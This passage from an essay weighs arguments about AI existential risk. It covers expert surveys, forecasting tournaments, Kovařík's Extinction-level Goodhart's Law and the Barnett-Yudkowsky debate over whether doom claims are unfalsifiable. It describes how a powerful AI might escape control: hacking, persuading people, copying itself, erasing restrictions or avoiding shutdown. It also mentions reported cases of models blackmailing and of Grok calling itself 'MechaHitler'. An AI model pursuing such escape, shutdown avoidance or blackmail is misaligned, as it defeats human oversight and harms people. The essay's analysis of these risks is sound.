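This works well against the argument from fiction. How an idea reached Bob is a clue to its quality, and he doesn't need the clue if he can judge the quality directly. It works less well against the suspicion of Alice. A clever arguer's skill lies in what she leaves out, and Bob has to read her opponents as well as her argument to find the omissions.

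The commenter who had brought up Marxism replied that this overestimated the arguments and underestimated the heuristic. The reply resembles Scott Alexander's worry about the persuasive amateur historian.

Suppose the surface features leave Bob 10% confident that Alice's argument is sound. He then studies it and finds it convincing. If sound arguments convince him 90% of the time and unsound ones 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 3:1 and his confidence rises to 25%. A second reader who judges arguments equally well but has no initial suspicion would go from 50% to 75%. Both have read the whole argument, yet the heuristics still leave them 50 percentage points apart. If unsound arguments convinced them only one time in a thousand, both would end above 99% and the heuristics would hardly matter. So the rule about screening off is right for subjects in which careful readers seldom go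 wrong, but it isn't obvious that the future of AI is one of them.

### How people reach very low estimates

King also claimed that people arrive at a very low probability of AI catastrophe only by gut reaction. The little polling there is suggests otherwise. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* cites a UK poll of people who put the risk below 1%. About a third said AI would not be able to defeat humanity, and about a third said it would not want to. The most common reason, given by 61%, was that something else would destroy civilization first. The respondents may have invented these reasons when the pollster asked, but they don't sound much like Bob, who trusts human progress to continue.

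Public sceptics also have reasons, one of which Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct as the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. According to this argument, before a superintelligence could kill everyone, humans would have to build it, let it run the economy or get hold of weapons, and then fail to switch it off. In Steven Pinker's version, the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. The reply is that a superintelligence could get around the later checkpoints by hacking, persuading people or copying itself. The first checkpoint requires people to recognize the danger in time and to cooperate, and no leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023. Many sceptics would dispute this reply's assumption that the machine would be very capable. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that humans could prevent the catastrophe, while Bob needs a reason to think that they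 almost certainly will.

The paper's third argument, from human frailty, is that AI endangers humanity only through human recklessness or malice, so society should work on those and needn't devote many resources to scenarios of AI takeover. Like the Distraction Argument, this is advice about priorities, and someone could accept both and still think the risk was 10%. King is therefore wrong that sceptics have only a gut feeling, but none of these three popular arguments would persuade anyone that the risk is as low as one in a thousand.

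Experts may be different. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and about 9% were safety researchers. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and the other sees it as a potential agent with drives of its own. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks.

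Many of Field's respondents knew little about the case for x-risk they were judging. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, and it is central to the case. Among respondents who knew "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some of the scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

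This weakly supports King. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it. Field also ran an experiment, giving each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the texts were too small to be significant. But only 87 people reached that stage, or about 22 per text, and five minutes of reading is a poor test of how studying the subject in depth would change opinions.

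Some of the written answers show that sceptics don't all share Bob's reasons. One respondent listed as a misconception the idea that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Bob's whole first argument extrapolates from a graph, but another respondent complained that a text extrapolated naively from one, and said that anyone who could predict the future from trends would be a rich investor.

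A much longer test took place in April and May 2023, while King was writing. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics were two experts in the field and nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. For eight weeks they read, wrote forecasts and argued, online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

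The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received since GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had said. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for their continued disagreement. The organizers chose the sceptics for their scepticism, so the small change in their estimate is weaker evidence than it would be from a random sample. Even so, they gave the 0.12% estimate after 80 hours of work, so it was not a gut reaction.

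They stayed there partly because they reasoned as Bob does, but more carefully. They assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that humans had often wiped out less intelligent species on arrival, such as the large mammals of most continents. The two groups also disagreed about particulars, including how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill every human and how well society would respond. King's "only" is therefore too strong, although even people who have studied the case rely heavily on general rules of thumb.

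The sceptics were also less dismissive than their figure of 0.12% suggests. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and much of their disagreement with the concerned group was about timing. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people miserable within the next thousand years, against 40% from the concerned group.

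The assumption of slow change has since proved unreliable, at least for AI itself. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up to the institute's earlier, larger tournament found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI systems went on to achieve. The experts had also underestimated progress. This should make Bob less sure that he has centuries to spare, though it does not show what a highly capable system would do.

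Rosenberg and colleagues also asked what would change the participants' minds. One of the best questions they found was whether an independent evaluator would report by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Theory had barely changed the sceptics' minds, but they said they would raise their estimates if they saw such abilities demonstrated.

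## Kovařík on dangers that cannot be demonstrated

Some people doubt AI x-risk because nobody has demonstrated it by mathematical proof or experiment. This objection is separate from the objection that the risk sounds ridiculous. The fear of setting fire to the atmosphere, for example, sounded absurd but could be checked by calculation. A warning about AI can sound sober and still rest on analogies and thought experiments.

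Vojtěch Kovařík discussed this second kind of doubt in a 2024 LessWrong comment. He was replying to Matthew Barnett's criticism of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while Barnett put it below 20%. Barnett complained that MIRI's arguments were informal and yielded hardly any new predictions about what would happen before the catastrophe. They therefore looked unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could prove them wrong.

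Kovařík agreed that a lack of rigorous support is usually evidence against a claim, and that this rule protects people from conspiracy theories and from believing in invisible dragons. Although he also agreed that people should be suspicious of anyone who says "but my case is an exception", he argued that AI x-risk is one.

### A case in three steps

Kovařík starts from a simplified case for x-risk:

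1. Some important future AI systems will pursue goals, in the sense that people can predict their behaviour well by assuming that they are trying to maximise something.
2. A sudden jump in ability is possible, from an AI that pursues its goal badly to one that pursues it very well and can treat humans and other AI systems as just another part of its surroundings.
3. For virtually any goal specification, a good enough job of maximising it leaves every human dead.

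Kovařík thinks strong confidence about the first or second step is unjustified in either direction, and he knew of no public writing that would support a figure such as 80% for or against. In his comment, he defends only the claim that even if the third step is true, people should not expect to be able to demonstrate it.

### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

Kovařík named the third step after Goodhart's law, an idea from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovařík, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) define the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law as the hypothesis that "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme," results in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true.

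A goal specification could be a reward function, which scores each state of the world so that the AI can maximise the total over a long period. "Virtually any" allows for exceptions such as trivial goals (for example, shutting down immediately) and a perfect description of human values, which Kovařík thinks is possible in theory. In one more precise version of the phrase, he says that civilisation would fail to write a safe specification even if it did nothing else for five years.

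The paper gives the example of an AI that has to maximise the number of smiling humans. It might discover that microscopic pictures of smiling humans satisfy the specification even better, and that the way to get the most pictures is to dismantle much of the Earth. In a companion post, Kovařík turns this into a formal condition. A goal g ranks all possible states of the world, and it encourages extinction if there is some state ω₀ such that

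every state ω with ω ≥ ω₀ in g's ranking is one in which everybody is dead.

People can survive in the lower part of the ranking, where the AI has produced only a moderate number of smiles. According to the law, the set of goals with this property is large, but Kovařík doesn't settle what "large" means.

In the weak version, for every such goal there is some amount of optimisation that kills everyone. In a stronger, "uniform" version, a single amount of optimisation kills everyone whichever of these goals the AI has. If one goal becomes deadly at 10 units of optimisation and another at 1,000, the weak version is true of both, and the uniform version is true with a threshold of 1,000. But a developer couldn't use either version to work out whether an AI with the second goal is safe at 500 units. That would take a quantitative version, which would relate a goal and the amount of optimisation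 to how good or bad the result is. No such version exists yet, and in his announcement of the paper, Kovařík calls some of his unpublished work "pseudo-math" because nobody has a formal definition of optimisation power.

So the weak law can be true without AI being dangerous. The extreme may be unreachable, developers may choose goals that don't require extreme effort, or they may be able to correct a goal each time the results get worse. Kovařík makes the first of these points in *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, the overview of his posts, where he says that a reader might accept the law but remain sceptical about AI risk.

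A commenter under the announcement found literal extinction an odd thing to study, because it depends on questions that are hard to judge, such as whether aliens would pay an AI to preserve some humans. Kovařík replied that his point didn't depend on choosing literal extinction, since he was asking what a model must contain to be useful for assessing the argument.

### Why a simple model would miss the danger

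Kovařík and his co-authors explain their method with an example about a rocket. Alice has pointed a rocket straight at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model doesn't have to be accurate in every respect to test Bob's argument, but it does have to include the Moon's motion. They apply the same reasoning to a typical argument for the law.

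| Step in the argument | What a model needs in order to test it |
|---|---|
| People will describe their values imperfectly, because ideas such as "happy" and "alive" are hard to define in terms of physics | These ideas are not basic building blocks of the model |
| An imperfect goal gives the AI a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because almost everything is a possible resource | The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything |
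| Enough disruption kills everyone, because humans depend on their bodies and their environment | Some outcomes represent human extinction |
| Restrictions fail against a powerful enough AI | At least one of: other agents that respond flexibly, a way for the AI to copy itself, restrictions that are part of the environment, or effects unknown to the designer |

The paper illustrates the last row with a power-seeking robot that people keep because it can answer difficult questions. They draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a human to act for it, upload its code to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or discover a way of manipulating people that nobody had foreseen. None of this could happen in a board game whose rules forbid leaving the circle.

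Kovařík and colleagues add two general conditions. The model's designers must have at least tried to make it reasonably accurate, and an outstanding team of experts must be able to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. Some variants of poker meet the second condition, but the real world meets all the conditions except that one.

Simplicity makes a model easy to analyse, but it also makes the model's goals easy to keep safe. In his comment, Kovařík lists five ways to do this in simple environments. His usual example is a gridworld, a toy world in which an agent moves between squares.

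- The environment contains no humans, or the ones it contains cannot die.
- It has no resources worth seizing.
- A simple formula says when the humans are extinct, so the designer can attach a huge penalty to that outcome.
- Only a few actions kill humans, so the designer can penalise those.
- A simple rule limits the agent's impact, such as a ban on going beyond certain squares.

Even models that researchers built to illustrate AI risk have this feature. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe an AI that divides resources among several things people value. If its goal omits one of them, the AI takes resources away from it to spend on the others. This is a serious problem in reality, where nobody has a complete list of what people value. But in the model the list is there, as a₁ to a_L, and Kovařík points out that a designer could therefore tell the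 AI to maximise

U = min(a₁, …, a_L)

The AI's score is then the level of the lowest item, so it gains nothing by depriving any item of resources. The model illustrates how an omission could be disastrous, but anyone in the world it describes could easily write a safe goal.

Kovařík conjectures that the law fails in every reasonably accurate model that is simple enough to analyse. He requires accuracy because anyone can invent a world in which the law is true. He describes one whose states are infinite strings of digits, where a single random string stands for utopia and all the others for extinction. The law holds there because nobody could specify the good string, but the example is not evidence about AI.

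The conjecture is unproven. The paper says only that each condition "seems" to make a model more complex, and that the risk "might" therefore be invisible to existing scientific methods. One simple and fairly realistic model in which safe goals were hard to find would refute the conjecture. It also depends on how much complexity mathematicians can handle, which changes as their tools improve. Scientists in other fields do demonstrate dangers with simplified models. Kovařík doesn't count global warming as undemonstrable, since many people accept that simplified climate models are accurate enough to be informative.

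But he has a good reason to treat AI differently. A climate model can leave out most of the world and keep the physics that matters, but a formal model of AI extinction has to define which outcomes count as extinction. If that definition is a simple formula, the AI's designer can use it to make the AI's goal safe. A model with a long and awkward definition is still possible, but it would be harder to analyse.

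Experiments have a different problem, which is that a direct test of the law could kill everyone. The paper argues that even indirect tests usually involve building powerful AI, which adds to the danger if there is any. But it allows that researchers might split the question into parts and study each in a manageable model. For example, they could test whether an AI gets around restrictions without testing whether it would kill anyone.

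### How much a missing proof should count

Kovařík gives no numbers, but Bayes' rule shows what his argument would change. Suppose Bob gives AI x-risk a probability of 10%, and suppose rigorous support would certainly be missing if the claim were false. When Bob learns that the support is missing, his new probability depends on how likely it would be to be missing if the claim were true.

If he thinks researchers would probably have found a proof by now, he might say 30%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.3:1, which lowers his odds from 1:9 to 1:30, or about 3%. If he accepts Kovařík's argument, he might say 95%, and his estimate falls only to about 9.5%.

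So the argument could triple Bob's final estimate without providing evidence that AI is dangerous. Kovařík says the missing support is no reason for anyone to go above their prior, but people who have already lowered their estimates because of it should partly reverse the change.

His one-line summary, however, is broader than his argument. The summary makes an exception for AI x-risk as a whole, but the argument about simple environments concerns only the third step. Researchers can study the AI systems they build for evidence that these systems pursue goals and that their abilities jump suddenly. If they found none, Bob could still count that against the first two steps.

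### The bunker and the colonies

In June 2024, Kovařík asked LessWrong readers for other truths that would look false and untestable from the wrong position. His best example was Newton's theory of gravity, as it would look to people who have spent their whole lives in an underground bunker. They see things fall, so they conclude that things fall down. The theory that all objects attract one another would seem stranger and more complicated to them. No two objects in the bunker visibly attract each other, and Kovařík thought the theory made no predictions that the inhabitants could realistically check.

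A reader objected that they could easily perform the Cavendish experiment, which measures the tiny gravitational pull between lead balls and works indoors. The reader thought the hard part would be coming up with Newton's theory. Kovařík agreed that this was a good point. He added that a fair comparison with AI should let the inhabitants reach the theory by reasoning, since people thought of AI x-risk before anyone had built a powerful AI. He wrote that this "does break my example somewhat", though he imagined that a sceptic in the bunker would find some other explanation for the experiment's result.

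The objection is serious because it describes people who think a claim is untestable when they just haven't thought of the test. Someone could say the same about AI x-risk. Another reader offered a better example from cosmology. In about 100 billion years, distant galaxies will have receded out of sight, and astronomers will see all matter gathered in one lump. They will be unable to test the true claim that there are billions of other galaxies. This example shows that untestable truths can exist, but not how common they are among untestable claims.

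Readers also questioned Kovařík's wording. He had asked when "unfalsifiable implies false" is incorrect. One reader replied that being hard to check doesn't suggest that a claim is false, but that it is suspicious when people make a hard-to-check claim with high confidence. Kovařík agreed, and said he should have asked when it is wrong to treat unfalsifiability as *evidence* against a claim. Someone then pointed out that if X is unfalsifiable, so is not-X, and unfalsifiability can hardly be evidence against both.

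This is correct when no observation could bear on the question. But Barnett complained partly that MIRI had produced no good evidence *for* its view, which concerns evidence on only one side. If true claims of some kind tend to leave evidence, then finding none counts against the claim. Kovařík's argument withstands the objection for the same reason, since it concerns how likely the evidence would be to turn up if the law were true.

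He also described a world in which the law would be clearly false, and credited the idea to the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. In that world, humanity begins work on advanced AI only after sending out colonies at nearly the speed of light, and some of them are already too far away for anything from Earth to reach. A short argument from physics would then prove that an AI built on Earth could never kill everyone. The law can therefore be proved false in some circumstances, unlike the claim that an invisible dragon exists, whose believers explain away every test. But the example does not help determine whether the law holds for a humanity that still lives on one planet.

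### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

In November 2025, Barnett returned to his complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. He wrote it with Erdil and Besiroglu, the other founders of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. The three want a theory that also makes testable predictions about weaker systems, and they say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. The book's main chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals contains a dialogue between two aliens and a series of scenes at an imaginary company, but they say it contains almost no empirical research.

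They also argue that the available evidence is reassuring. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and the essay says users rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence, because a company that trains a chatbot to seem friendly will get one that seems friendly, whatever its goals. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would justify suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is trying to poison the office.

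The comparison is less helpful than it looks. People trust the coworker because they know a lot about humans and how rarely anyone poisons cookies. They have no comparable experience with machines more capable than themselves, which are the subject of the dispute.

In the LessWrong post *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. replied that no existing model could survive without humans or take over the world, so it would gain nothing by rebelling. If so, both sides should expect roughly the good behaviour we see today. Suppose that AI systems that will become dangerous have only a 10% chance of being caught plotting at this early stage, and that safe ones are never caught. Then catching no systems plotting would lower a 10% estimate that AI will become dangerous to about 9%.

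But Yudkowsky and Soares can't use this defence selectively. They list cases of bad behaviour that they say their theory of alien drives predicts, including a model resorting to blackmail and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". If those cases raise the probability of the theory, their absence would have lowered it. Barnett and colleagues say the listed behaviour is distinctly human, which would support a different theory. S.K. thinks GPT-4o's obsession with spirals is hard to explain as a human drive, and adds that human drives would be little comfort anyway, since humans have committed genocide.

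A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay wrote that if someone argues that a future technology logically implies a risk, it is "silly" to respond that there is no empirical evidence. That would be fair if the argument relied on logic alone, but its premises include claims about how training works and how quickly abilities will grow, and people can be wrong about those in ways that only observation would reveal.

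Participants in the earlier thread had already debated whether a theory of doom should predict anything before the end. One said that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also say where it will be along the way. Another cited a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. Barnett accepted that some endpoints are easier to predict than the steps before them, but he had seen no compelling reason to think AI has such an endpoint, let alone one in which everyone dies. The atom is a good example because physicists have measured its half-life, but nobody has a comparable measurement for AI.

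Kovařík's 2024 comment already contains a reply to part of the 2025 essay. The friendliness of current chatbots is weak evidence against the third step, because we can learn little from it about what would happen if an AI pursued a goal to the extreme. The essay is a stronger objection to the second step. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages in which it is strong enough to cause trouble but too weak to take over, so developers can find and fix problems. They compare AI at these stages to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which cannot conquer the world. They say OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 through this kind of repeated correction.

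Kovařík had allowed for this when he listed repeated correction among the reasons AI might be safe even if the weak law is true. The 2024 paper is more cautious. If developers keep correcting an AI according to what people approve of, the AI ends up maximising long-term human approval, which is another goal specification to which the law might apply. Kovařík doesn't seem to have replied to the essay. His LessWrong posts up to April 2025, under the name VojtaKovarik, include nothing on the subject after the question about the bunker.

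In the 2024 thread, Barnett put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 10–20% this century and about 1% within five years. He never used the lack of evidence to reach the tiny probabilities that King attributes to sceptics.
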